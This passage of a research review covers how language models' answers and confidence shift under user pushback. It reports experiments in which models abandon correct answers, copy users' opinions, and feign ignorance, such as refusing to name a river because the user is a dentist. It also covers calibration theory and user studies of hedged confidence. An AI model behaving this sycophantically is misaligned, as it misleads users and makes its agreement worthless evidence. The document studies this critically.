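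ECE@T can rise even if confidence stays the same. Suppose a model is 70% confident and right 70% of the time, and persuasion then lowers its accuracy to 50%. If it remains 70% confident, its calibration error rises from zero to 20%. Similarly, Llama became overconfident on the second turn because it switched from right answers to wrong ones without a matching drop in confidence.

Confidence, measured by sequence likelihood, even rose in some conversations. Averaged over three sets of questions, Llama had switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23.7% of the conversations where its sequence likelihood rose. Users can't see sequence likelihood, so this figure doesn't mean that Llama *sounded* surer in those conversations.

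Zhang and colleagues also computed the error over all turns together, and for Llama on TriviaQA it was only 9.36%. Errors in opposite directions can cancel when answers from different turns share a bin. Anyone who checked only the pooled figure would miss most of the damage on the second turn. (Their remedy, MTCal, trains a small separate network to estimate confidence at each turn.)

Persuasive messages usually do two things at once: they express disagreement and they supply another answer. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, separates the two. In this October 2026 study, each conversation began with the same question and first answer, and only the user's second message varied. These are the results for Qwen2.5 7B on 200 TriviaQA questions, of which it initially got 119 right and 81 wrong:

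| User's second message | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Accuracy afterwards | Change in stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 | 57.0% | −0.10 |
| Agrees | 2 | 8 | 56.5% | −0.10 |
| Objects, offers no answer | 12 | 71 | 30.0% | −0.16 |
| States the right answer | 57 | 10 | 83.0% | −0.08 |
| Objects and states the right answer | 65 | 15 | 84.5% | −0.15 |
| States a wrong answer | 1 | 77 | 21.5% | −0.14 |
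| Objects and states a wrong answer | 0 | 30 | 44.5% | −0.17 |

(The right answers "lost" after the user states the right answer are mostly scoring errors, where the first reply was correct in a form that the automatic marking missed.)

Tran concludes that the effect of a user's message comes almost entirely from the answer it states, not from the disagreement it expresses. This is true of corrections. Stating the right answer fixed nearly as many errors without an objection as with one. Across models from 3 to 14 billion parameters, it fixed at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing did.

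An objection that offered no alternative overturned 71 of the 119 right answers, or 60%. The new answers were scattered, which Tran compares to added randomness. A user who says only "I think that's wrong" gives the model little reason to abandon a right answer and no information about a better one, so in this model such an objection is almost entirely harmful.

Stated confidence fell after every message in the table, including agreement. Under Bayes' rule, a user's agreement should raise confidence a little, or leave it unchanged if the user would agree with any answer. Confidence fell least when the user simply stated the right answer, but it still fell even though accuracy had jumped to 83%. This model's stated confidence seems to drop because the conversation continues, whatever the user says. The effect depends on the model, since Phi-4's stated confidence rose after all four main messages,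 and two other sizes of Qwen2.5 became slightly more confident when the user agreed.

Tran then looked at the 81 answers that were still wrong after the question was repeated once. Repeating it up to the fifth turn corrected two of them, and asking in a fresh chat corrected none. Inviting the model to abstain also corrected none. The model abstained on 94% of these errors, but also on 62% of the answers that had stayed right. When the user supplied the right answer, the model adopted it in 75% to 95% of cases, depending on the wording. In two preregistered repetitions on four models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, every message that didn't supply an answer corrected fewer than 15% of such errors.

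The fresh-chat result is partly due to the method. Tran's models always chose the most probable next token, so the same question in a new chat should produce nearly the same answer every time. Chat products usually add some randomness, so starting over may work a little better there. Still, the result is a problem for someone who suspects a mistake but doesn't know the right answer, because a repeated answer is weak evidence that it is true, and an objection may lead the model to abandon a right answer as easily as a wrong one.

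Retrieved text helped only if it contained the answer. When the user's message included one retrieved sentence with the answer, models corrected 67% to 76% of persistent errors. When it included the best sentence without the answer, they corrected 2% to 12%, and the same kind of sentence made them abandon 22% to 70% of their right answers.

### Which confidence moved?

Tran also tracked four signals through the same Qwen2.5 7B conversations: stated confidence, sequence likelihood, *P(True)* and a *probe*. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its own answer is true. The probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity to predict whether the model's first answers were right. Tran did not change the probe after training it. If all four signals measured a single degree of belief, they would rise and fall together.

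The four confidence measures moved differently. When the user just asked again, stated confidence fell by 0.10 on average, sequence likelihood rose by 0.14, the probe rose by 0.15 and P(True) did not change. When the user objected and named a wrong answer, P(True) fell by 0.26 and sequence likelihood rose slightly. The next table shows how this objection affected calibration error and discrimination, measured by AUC.

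| Signal | Calibration error before | Calibration error after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Sequence likelihood | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Probe | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| P(True) | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Persuasion made the model's confidence much worse when measured by sequence likelihood, but appeared to improve it when measured by stated confidence. Calibration did not actually improve. Qwen's average stated confidence fell from 28% to 10% after the objection while its accuracy fell from 59% to 44%, so it was underconfident by about 30 percentage points both times. Its stated confidence may have become better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones, but this result comes from a single model and a single type of message.

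For the same model and the same source of questions, Zhang and colleagues found that the error in stated confidence went up by about 15 percentage points. The two studies worded their messages differently, and probably their requests for a confidence rating too. Stated confidence in small models appears to be so sensitive to wording that such differences can reverse the direction of the result.

Kumaran offers a partial explanation for the split, with experiments suggesting that stated confidence reflects how ready a model is to stand by its answer. In the four models that answered without extended reasoning, stated ratings separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.51 to 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for corrected token probabilities. After Kumaran removed everything the stated ratings shared with the token probabilities, the remainder still predicted whether the model would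 later commit to its answer, but predicted correctness barely better than chance. Stated ratings also tracked commitment better than correctness in four reasoning models, including a preview of Gemini 3 Flash.

If a model's stated confidence expresses its readiness to commit, a user's objection could plausibly lower it without changing the model's evidence. This is a conjecture, because Kumaran's design had no user who objected. In Tran's data, stated confidence fell after agreement too, which readiness to commit doesn't obviously explain.

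Some of the movement in a model's confidence may come from its own earlier replies. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a separate effect from sycophancy and tests it with follow-up questions that ask for more detail without agreeing or disagreeing. Studies of pushback need a similar comparison. Qwen's confidence fell by 0.17 after an objection that included a wrong answer, but it also fell by 0.10 after a request to answer again. Without the second result, the whole 0.17 fall would look like deference to the user.

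### The user reveals who they are

Users also say things about themselves that have no bearing on the question. *Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested three Claude models, two Llama models and DeepSeek-R1 on factual questions preceded by a short self-description, for example that the user was an aspiring shipbroker or a high school student. The study measured accuracy and style, but not confidence or calibration.

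Accuracy depended on how the user was described, most of all in the oldest Claude model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 87.6% to 60.0% when the description was unrelated to the question, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed at about 92%. On harder biomedical questions, unrelated descriptions lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 53.2% to 44.1%. On SimpleQA, a set of short but difficult factual questions, it scored 31.5% with no description, 16.0% when the user was described as sceptical and 14.5% when described as credulous. In all of these tests, the system prompt instructed the models to be objective.

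The models' failures in this study are more relevant to confidence than its measures suggest, because many were claims of ignorance, the lowest confidence a model can state. Akpinar and colleagues examined 2,000 cases in which an unrelated description of the user had changed whether the answer was right. In 868 of them, the model claimed not to know something that it had answered without the description. One model told an orthodontist that it couldn't name the river that flows through the Iron Gate gorge because its knowledge was focused on dentistry.

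The closest thing to a direct measure of confidence was another model's rating of whether each reply acknowledged limitations or uncertainty. Replies to a conspiracy theorist acknowledged them more often, possibly because more of those replies were refusals. The experiment doesn't show whether the assistant's confidence matched its accuracy for each kind of user. If its accuracy drops by 28 points for users with an irrelevant hobby or job, its confidence should drop by the same amount for those users.

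### How far the findings carry over to frontier models

In *PARROT*, from late 2025, GPT-5 switched to an expert's false claim only about 1% of the time, but it seemed much easier to sway in a medical test from March 2026. *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models 897 diagnostic questions and 1,000 biomedical research questions with the answers yes, no or maybe. After answering, each model faced four objections of increasing force: mild confusion, a restated misconception, a personal anecdote and open scepticism about AI. The table shows the percentage of answers that the model had not yet changed.

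| Model | Diagnosis, after 1 objection | Diagnosis, after 4 | Research question, after 1 | Research question, after 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.2 | 81.3 | 89.7 | 49.7 |
| GPT-5 | 93.0 | 83.3 | 62.0 | 17.4 |
| GPT-4o | 73.6 | 38.6 | 44.8 | 7.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.1 | 16.1 | 53.4 | 15.5 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed more than half of its diagnoses after a user expressed mild confusion, despite a system prompt instruction to be consistent. In *PARROT*, the same model switched to only 7% of the false claims. Unlike the diagnosis test, *PARROT* presented each claim once, before the model had answered, and required a reply in a fixed format. A model that resists a single assertion can evidently still change its answer in a conversation.

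On the research questions, most models were more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one. After four objections, GPT-5 had abandoned 88.4% of its right answers and 68.4% of its wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only model more likely to abandon a wrong answer. Kim and colleagues conclude that models are more confident in defending wrong answers, but they didn't measure confidence, and there is another possible explanation. The OpenAI models tended to choose "maybe" and stick to it, so if many of their initial "maybe" answers were wrong, wrong answers would look better defended. The study also counts a move from "yes" to "maybe" as a change of answer, though it is really a loss of confidence.

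In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) challenged four leading models with "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!" on 200 reasoning and mathematics questions, and also asked them to state their confidence as a number. Some models abandoned correct answers under pressure, while others kept them and stated confidence that better matched their correctness. Initial accuracy alone didn't explain this difference.

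Newer models may do better. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the model as markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, though slightly more likely to give replies that are too discouraging or dismissive. But less sycophancy overall doesn't show whether a model's confidence is equally accurate for users who agree with it and users who don't.

Two findings from small models have support in larger ones. Shapira and colleagues found that models moved towards an asserted answer whether or not the prompt presented it as the user's belief, which fits Tran's result that the supplied answer matters more than the user's stance. Kumaran's finding that stated confidence tracks commitment also held in large models, including GPT-4o and a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.

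These numbers can't be used as estimates for current assistants. Llama's calibration error was 26% after one persuasive message, but a current assistant might do much better after one false claim and much worse after four objections.

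## What users lose when confidence follows their own opinion

When an assistant reaches the same answer as a user without seeing hers, she has good reason to be more confident in it. She has less reason if the assistant tends to adopt whatever she thinks. A worked example with invented numbers shows how much she can lose.

Suppose a user answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 60 right. An assistant that hasn't seen her answers gets 80 right. Its errors are independent of hers, so it does equally well on the questions she gets right and the ones she gets wrong. Both are right on 48 questions and both are wrong on 8. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question must match, so the user and the assistant agree on 56 questions and are right on 48 of them.

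Now suppose the assistant sees her answers first. Where it would have disagreed, it adopts her answer half of the time, whoever is right.

| Out of 100 questions | Independent assistant | Assistant that gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 48 | 54 |
| Both wrong | 8 | 24 |
| Only the assistant right | 32 | 16 |
| Only the user right | 12 | 6 |
| They agree | 56 | 78 |
| Share of agreements that are right | 86% | 69% |
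| They disagree | 44 | 22 |
| Share of disagreements where the assistant is right | 73% | 73% |
| Assistant's accuracy | 80% | 70% |

An assistant that gives way to her opinion agrees with her more often, but its agreement is weaker evidence that she is right. The independent assistant agrees with 80% of her right answers and 20% of her wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 4. The one that gives way agrees with 90% and 60%, a ratio of only 1.5. If she doesn't know about the change and still assumes that an answer is 86% likely to be right when the assistant agrees, she will be overconfident by 17 percentage points on more than three quarters of her questions.

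In 56 of the 78 agreements, the assistant would have given the same answer anyway, and 86% of these answers are right. In the other 22, it copies her answer, and only 6 (27%) are right. She would do well to reverse her answer in those 22 cases, but she can't tell them from the other 56.

Each disagreement is as informative as before, but she sees half as many. Suppose she accepts every answer they share and looks up the rest. She does 44 searches and ends with 8 wrong answers using the independent assistant, compared with 22 searches and 24 wrong answers using the one whose confidence follows her opinion. The worse assistant probably seems better to her because it contradicts her less and saves her work.

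In this example, the assistant should keep its answer whether or not the user agrees, but adjust its confidence using Bayes' rule. When the two disagree, the assistant's answer is still right 73% of the time, so it should lower its confidence from 80% to 73%. When they agree, it should raise its confidence to 86%.

If the user were right 90% of the time, the assistant should adopt her answer whenever they disagreed, which would raise its accuracy from 80% to 90%. But it would agree with her on everything, so she would learn nothing from its answers.

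An honest confidence figure doesn't repair the damage either. The assistant that gives way could attach "70%" to every answer and be almost perfectly calibrated both when the user agrees with the answer (69% correct) and when she disagrees (73%). She would still lose the answers that are right 86% of the time, because the assistant has mixed them with copies of her own.

Inflated agreement has also occurred when doctors used a real model. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 US doctors written cases and a customised version of GPT-4, now an old model. In one arm, doctors pasted in their own three leading diagnoses with the case, and the system prompt instructed the model to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a later check of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the model's "independent" list 48% of the time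 when the model had received them, compared with 3% when it hadn't. Of the doctors who pasted in their diagnoses, 97% said the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their own list.

The overlap alone doesn't show how many of the matching diagnoses were right, and the AI did help the doctors overall, raising their average score from 75% to 82%. They may still have been surer than an independent second opinion would have made them. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* hypothesizes that this could become a loop, in which a clinician's mistake shapes the model's answer and the model's confident answer then seems to validate the clinician.

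### What reliance rates leave out

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two rates, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Both leave out cases where the user and the assistant agree, so they can't be used to measure the harm in the example. Suppose the user switches to the assistant's answer in three quarters of their disagreements, regardless of who is right. Her relative AI reliance is 75% and her relative self-reliance is 25% with either assistant. But she gets 75 out of 100 final answers right with the independent assistant and, on average, 67.5 with the one that gives way.

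*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defends the exclusion by arguing that a match doesn't show whether the person relied on the AI. But an assistant that has seen the person's answer may have created the match, and the more often it does this, the more questions the analysis excludes. In the example, the number of excluded questions rises from 56 to 78.

The older method of counting final answers does show a change, since the user ends up with 85% of the assistant's wrong answers in the first case and 95% in the second. However, under-reliance measured by the same method falls from 10% to 6%, because fewer of the assistant's right answers contradict her. A researcher who reported only under-reliance would conclude that the sycophantic assistant had helped.

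Researchers can avoid the problem by recording all eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer. Only two of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used what they call the dominance view, which names all eight. But 20 of the 22 asked people for an answer before showing the advice, so most researchers probably already have the data they need.

Some medical researchers do report the full set, including *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, a study of lung cancer care. Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024), in *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors*, give the counts for 109 physicians who judged whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles, first alone and later with advice from an AI that hadn't seen their diagnoses:

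| First diagnosis and AI advice | Cases | Physician kept the diagnosis | Physician changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 853 | 795 | 58 |
| Both wrong | 150 | 131 | 19 |
| Only the AI right | 359 | 160 | 199 |
| Only the physician right | 146 | 82 | 64 |

These counts come close to the invented example. Physicians and AI agreed in 67% of the 1,508 cases, and 85% of the shared diagnoses were right. When they disagreed, the AI was right 71% of the time. But their errors weren't fully independent, presumably because some lesions are hard for everyone. The AI did better on lesions that the physician had diagnosed correctly (85%) than on the others (71%).

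Physicians ended with 413 wrong diagnoses, 189 of them (46%) in cases where they and the AI had initially agreed. Rates based on disagreements would leave out those 189 errors, even though this AI could not copy anyone. If it had adopted the physician's diagnosis in half of their disagreements, the diagnoses they agreed on would have been right only 74% of the time.

Another way to include agreements is to compare people with the best result they could have achieved. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) sets this benchmark by combining the person's own predictions with the AI's recommendations in the best possible way. In the example, the user does best by following the assistant every time, which gives 80 right answers with the independent assistant and 70 with the other. If she does so, she meets the benchmark in both cases, because the benchmark has also dropped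 by 10 points. To expose the loss, a researcher would have to calculate the benchmark from the answers the assistant gives before the user shares her opinion.

### How average calibration hides the fault

In the example so far, the assistant changes its answers. Users can also be worse off when it changes only its confidence, even if that confidence is perfectly calibrated on average.

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers at 70% confidence, and 70 of them are right. Half went to users who already favoured the answer and half to users who opposed it:

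| User's opinion of the answer | Answers given at 70% | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured it | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| Opposed it | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| All users | 100 | 70 | 70% |

Sycophancy could easily produce this pattern. The assistant might state 70% confidence when its evidence supports 50% but the user likes the answer, and also when its evidence supports 90% but the user dislikes it. These errors cancel in the average, so a standard correction that replaces each stated figure with the measured accuracy at that figure would leave 70% unchanged.

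How this harms a user depends on how sure she needs to be before she acts. If she needs 60% confidence, she will act on all of these answers, although only 50% of the ones she favoured are right. If she needs 80%, she will act on none of them, including the ones she opposed, 90% of which are right. The confidence figure misleads her about one group of answers or the other whenever she needs between 50% and 90%.

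In this example, when the assistant states the same confidence in two answers, the one the user already believed is less likely to be right. To use the stated confidence well, she would have to trust the assistant more when it contradicts her than when it agrees with her, which few people would think to do.

### Calibrated confidence can defeat every sensible rule

In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Nina Corvelo Benz and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez prove that this kind of reversal can occur with any AI adviser, sycophantic or not. Let $Y = 1$ if a claim is true and $0$ if it is false. Let $H$ be the user's confidence in the claim before she hears from the AI, and $B$ the AI's confidence. She then uses a rule $\pi$ based on $H$ and $B$ to make a yes-or-no decision $T$, such as whether to treat a patient, and receives a payoff $u(T, Y)$.

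A rule is *monotone* if more confidence never turns a yes into a no. If a doctor would treat when she and the AI are each 70% sure that treatment will help, she would also treat when each is 80% sure. This seems a minimal requirement for a sensible rule. According to the theorem, there are infinitely many situations in which the AI is perfectly calibrated and the user's confidence is informative (claims she is surer of are true at least as often), yet every monotone rule does worse than the best possible rule $\pi^*$:

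$$P(Y = 1 \mid B = b) = b \ \text{ for every } b, \quad \text{but} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[u(T,Y)] < \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[u(T,Y)] \ \text{ for every monotone } \pi.$$

The smallest construction in the proof uses three levels of confidence for the user and three for the AI. The next table uses invented figures to show how often a treatment would help for each combination that occurs. There are six such combinations, all equally common.

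| Doctor's confidence | AI says 40% | AI says 50% | AI says 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | – | – |
| Medium | 20% | 80% | – |
| High | 80% | 20% | 80% |

The AI is calibrated, since each column averages to the figure at its top. The doctor's confidence is also informative, because the rows average 20%, 50% and 60%. If she treats exactly the patients who are more likely than not to benefit, she decides correctly 80% of the time. But when the AI's confidence is 50%, that rule requires her to treat if her own confidence is medium and refuse if it is high. The best monotone rule treats both kinds of patient and is right 70% of the time.

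The table is contrived, and the theorem shows only that such cases exist, not how common they are. However, a single reversal makes every monotone rule suboptimal if it crosses the threshold at which the decision should change. The 70% example contains such a reversal for anyone whose threshold lies between 50% and 90%. Better modelling by the AI won't necessarily prevent the problem, because the doctor may know things that the AI doesn't. The theorem applies even to an AI that states the exact probability given everything it can see.

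The solution that Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose is *human-alignment*. It requires that when both the user and the AI are at least as confident in one case as in another, the claim is at least as likely to be true:

$$P(Y = 1 \mid H = h, B = b) \le P(Y = 1 \mid H = h', B = b') \quad \text{whenever } h \le h' \text{ and } b \le b'.$$

If this condition holds exactly, some monotone rule is optimal. If it fails by no more than $\alpha$, leaving aside a small share of cases, some monotone rule is close to optimal. With a payoff of 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is at most $2.5\alpha$, so violations of up to 2 percentage points reduce accuracy by at most 5 percentage points.

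One way to achieve alignment is to calibrate the AI separately at each level of the user's confidence, so that $P(Y = 1 \mid H = h, B = b) = b$ for every $h$. Computer scientists call calibration across many groups at once *multicalibration*. Here it amounts to calibration within user groups, with the user's level of confidence defining the group. The proof takes one line. If $h \le h'$ and $b \le b'$, then

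$$P(Y = 1 \mid H = h, B = b) = b \le b' = P(Y = 1 \mid H = h', B = b').$$

This remedy makes the AI's confidence depend on the user. In the 70% example, users who favoured the answer would now hear "50%" and users who opposed it would hear "90%". The adjustment is based on how often such users have turned out to be right, so it isn't sycophancy. The adjusted figure is pooled confidence, which already includes the user's opinion, so she shouldn't count that opinion again.

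An AI can satisfy both alignment and multicalibration without being useful. Suppose an assistant learns how often users at each level of confidence are right and reports that share back to them. It is calibrated at every level and perfectly aligned, provided that more confident users are right at least as often as less confident ones, but it gives users no information about the question itself. A test for sycophancy therefore also has to check whether an assistant's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones among users who hold the same opinion.

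Even ordinary calibration isn't always the best target for a confidence display. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports that, of three displays of a 94% accurate AI's confidence, only the one that understated the AI's certainty improved novices' own calibration after the AI was removed.

The 2023 paper also looks for a link between alignment and good decisions in existing data, with 15,063 predictions by 471 people on four tasks. People with AI advice outperformed the AI alone on only one task, recognising US cities in photographs, where alignment was best. But alignment was worst for guessing incomes from census data, and people with advice almost matched the AI there (AUC 0.799 against 0.800). They fell further behind when dating paintings (0.820 against 0.867), although alignment was much better. Because the four tasks also differ in other ways, comparing them can't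 isolate the effect of alignment.

### The card game

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) tested the effect directly in *Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making*. They recruited 703 people for an online card game. In each of 24 rounds, a player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards, and the computer drew one card from the pile. The player said how sure they were that it was red and guessed its colour. They then saw the AI's confidence and could revise both answers. A correct final guess won a point, worth £0.12, and a wrong one lost a point.

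The AI was calibrated by design. For each figure it could state, the game included one pile with more red cards than the figure implied and another with fewer by the same amount. Players knew only that the AI had seen the whole pile but might make errors.

The researchers varied alignment by changing which cards the players saw. One group saw a fair sample of the pile. A second group saw a sample that exaggerated the difference between the pile and the AI's figure, so a pile with more red cards than the AI implied looked redder than it was. A third group saw a sample that did the opposite, so such a pile looked less red than it was. At any given AI figure, a player in the third group who leaned towards red was therefore likely facing the pile with fewer red cards.

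A fourth group saw the same kinds of samples as the third but got a recalibrated AI. The researchers had used data from 302 of the 703 players to calculate the actual average number of red cards in the piles for each combination of four levels of player confidence and five levels of AI confidence. The recalibrated AI displayed those averages.

The maximum alignment error in the table is the largest drop in the chance of red from one situation to another in which neither the player's nor the AI's confidence is lower. The expected alignment error is the average of such drops over all pairs of situations, where a pair without a drop counts as zero.

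| Group | Maximum alignment error | Expected alignment error | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair sample | 0.06 | 0.00030 | 0.055 |
| Difference exaggerated | 0.10 | 0.00065 | 0.090 |
| Difference reversed | 0.20 | 0.00693 | 0.036 |
| Difference reversed, AI recalibrated | 0.12 | 0.00236 | 0.033 |

The worst-aligned group had a lower calibration error than the two well-aligned groups, so anyone choosing among the three set-ups by calibration alone would have picked the worst-aligned one.

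A guess counted as right if it named the more common colour in the pile. When players started with the wrong guess, those in the two well-aligned groups ended with the right one more often than those in the worst-aligned group, by at least 15 percentage points. When players started with the right guess, the well-aligned groups did slightly worse, by 1 and 2 percentage points.

The gain of 0.15 is large, but the theorem doesn't explain it. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez note that the best result a monotone rule could have achieved barely differed between the groups. They also found that the AI conflicted with the player's first guess more often in the well-aligned groups, which gave it more chances to help or mislead. This suggests the same mechanism as in the yes-or-no example, where players who start out wrong can't benefit from an AI that rarely contradicts them.

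The comparison between the third and fourth groups is more relevant to anyone designing an assistant, because there only the AI's figure changed. Recalibration raised the share of right final guesses by 0.02, both for players who had started wrong and for those who had started right. The evidence was strong only for those who had started right. The researchers expect a larger effect from finer recalibration, which is plausible since more than half of the maximum alignment error remained. For now, 0.02 is the best estimate from this game of what changing the assistant achieves. (In a follow-up, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, use the same data to argue that alignment also helps people learn over repeated decisions when to trust an AI.)

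The game differs from a conversation with a sycophantic chatbot in several ways. In the first three groups, the AI's figure didn't depend on the player's opinion, and the recalibrated AI used that opinion to correct for players' errors. The game manipulated the players' evidence but not the AI's, whereas a chatbot that adopts a user's answer discards its own evidence. Players saw only a number about a simple chance event, without the explanations, praise or apologies that a chatbot might add. They also saw the drawn card after every round, while people who ask a chatbot for advice may never find out whether it was right.

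## How people use the confidence an AI states

An assistant that stops adjusting its confidence to the user helps only if people use its stated confidence well. In most experiments on displayed confidence, everyone sees the same number or phrase for the same answer, whatever they believe. The results therefore give a rough upper limit on what stopping the adjustment could achieve.

The way an AI displays its confidence can change how often people accept its answers overall, or it can help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a user disagrees with an assistant on 100 yes-or-no questions and accepts its answer 60% of the time, whether or not it is right. If the assistant is right on 70 of these questions, she ends up with 54 right answers. A bolder tone that raises her acceptance to 80% across the board gives her 62. But if the assistant is right on only 30 questions, the same tone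 takes her from 46 right answers down to 38. Suppose instead that a better display leads her to accept 80% of the assistant's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. She then gets 74 right if the assistant is right on 70 questions, and 66 if it is right on 30. The better display helps in both cases, but raising acceptance across the board helps only when the assistant is right on more than half of the questions they disagree on.

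### Hedges, tone and detail

People respond strongly to verbal confidence. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases:

| Phrase before the answer | Share who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm not entirely sure, maybe it's" | 8% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
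| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the published shares are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so "pretty sure" may not be weaker than "fairly sure". But the difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. If an assistant switches from "I'm not sure" to "I am certain" because the user sounded certain, almost everyone might accept an answer they would otherwise have checked.

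Steyvers and colleagues tested whether well-chosen wording helps people judge an AI model's answers. They had 179 people read explanations in which the model sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure, at three different lengths. People were more confident in the answers when the model sounded surer. The researchers then kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, to simulate an assistant that hedges at the right times. These ratings were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones than the ratings of people who had read the model's ordinary explanations.

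On the multiple-choice questions, however, people's final answers did not become more accurate. They could tell which of the AI's answers were doubtful, but most didn't know enough to correct them. Better confidence estimates from the AI improve decisions only if the person has another source of answers, such as their own knowledge or a search engine.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, let people look things up. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions, and most of the participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on exactly four. In two groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The estimates from their statistical models were:

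| Group | Agreed with the AI | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedges had a statistically significant effect compared with the unhedged AI. This is surprising because the researchers had placed the hedges at random. "I'm not sure" was no more common on wrong answers than on right ones, so people couldn't have used it to tell which answers to reject. Yet people who saw these hedges were better at accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones overall. Since the AI was right half the time, the two columns together imply that people accepted about 67% of its wrong answers without hedges and 52% with first-person hedges, while they accepted about 95% or more of its right answers either way. These estimates are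 rough because the columns come from separate statistical models. In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues also attribute the gain to less over-reliance.

Hedges probably made people check the AI's answers. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. One participant wrote that when the AI seemed confident, "I assumed he was correct most of the time."

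When an AI is wrong half the time, anything that prompts people to check other sources is useful. The people without an AI, nearly all of whom searched the internet, did at least as well as any other group. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, hedges placed at random would mostly have wasted people's time. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system, by about a third of a point on a five-point scale. This gives companies a reason to avoid them.

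A more confident tone isn't always more persuasive. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 people rated factual claims and opinions on a slider before and after reading an AI response. The responses varied in detail and were hedged, plain or emphatic ("Undoubtedly"). Detailed responses in a plain tone moved beliefs the most. Emphatic responses also shifted beliefs towards the AI's position but were less effective at getting people to change sides.

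On the factual claims, people's accuracy rose from 63.3% to 80.0%. The AI was always right about facts, so anything that made people accept its answers would have raised their accuracy. The increase therefore doesn't show that people judged well which answers to accept. Across both tasks, the most common outcome was that the AI agreed with a person, who then became surer (28.7% of responses). In 21.0%, people switched to the AI's side. In 19.3%, they moved away from the AI's position, often because they had misunderstood which side it was on. This share fell to 12.2% when Wu and colleagues went by the position people *thought* the AI had taken. People moved away from the AI more often when it hedged.

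### Confidence as a number

Stating confidence as a number avoids some of the ambiguity of words, but people seldom notice when the number is wrong. In the first of two experiments in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People answered, saw an AI's answer and confidence, and then answered again. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. After ten practice photographs without feedback, only 29% of the people with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one identified the mismatch between its confidence and its accuracy.

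The second experiment, with another 126 people, added a warning. Before the practice round, people read whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and during the round they learned which answers were right. About three quarters now correctly identified an overconfident or underconfident AI. The table gives the results for the next 30 photographs, on which nobody got feedback.

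| AI's average confidence | Warning and feedback in practice | Switched to wrong advice | Did not switch to right advice | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 29.6% | 83.3% | 6.5 |
| 70% | No | 28.2% | 73.0% | 11.9 |
| 80% | No | 41.3% | 73.2% | 7.2 |
| 60% | Yes | 32.1% | 80.3% | 7.0 |
| 70% | Yes | 29.1% | 72.7% | 12.5 |
| 80% | Yes | 31.6% | 80.4% | 8.0 |

(The fourth column is high probably because it includes people who already had the right answer and had nothing to switch. The differences between groups are more informative than the levels.)

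Without a warning, an error of ten percentage points in the AI's average confidence reduced the benefit people got from its advice by about 40%. Errors in either direction made people worse at telling right advice from wrong, because overconfidence made them accept more wrong advice but no more right advice, and underconfidence made them reject more right advice but no more wrong advice.

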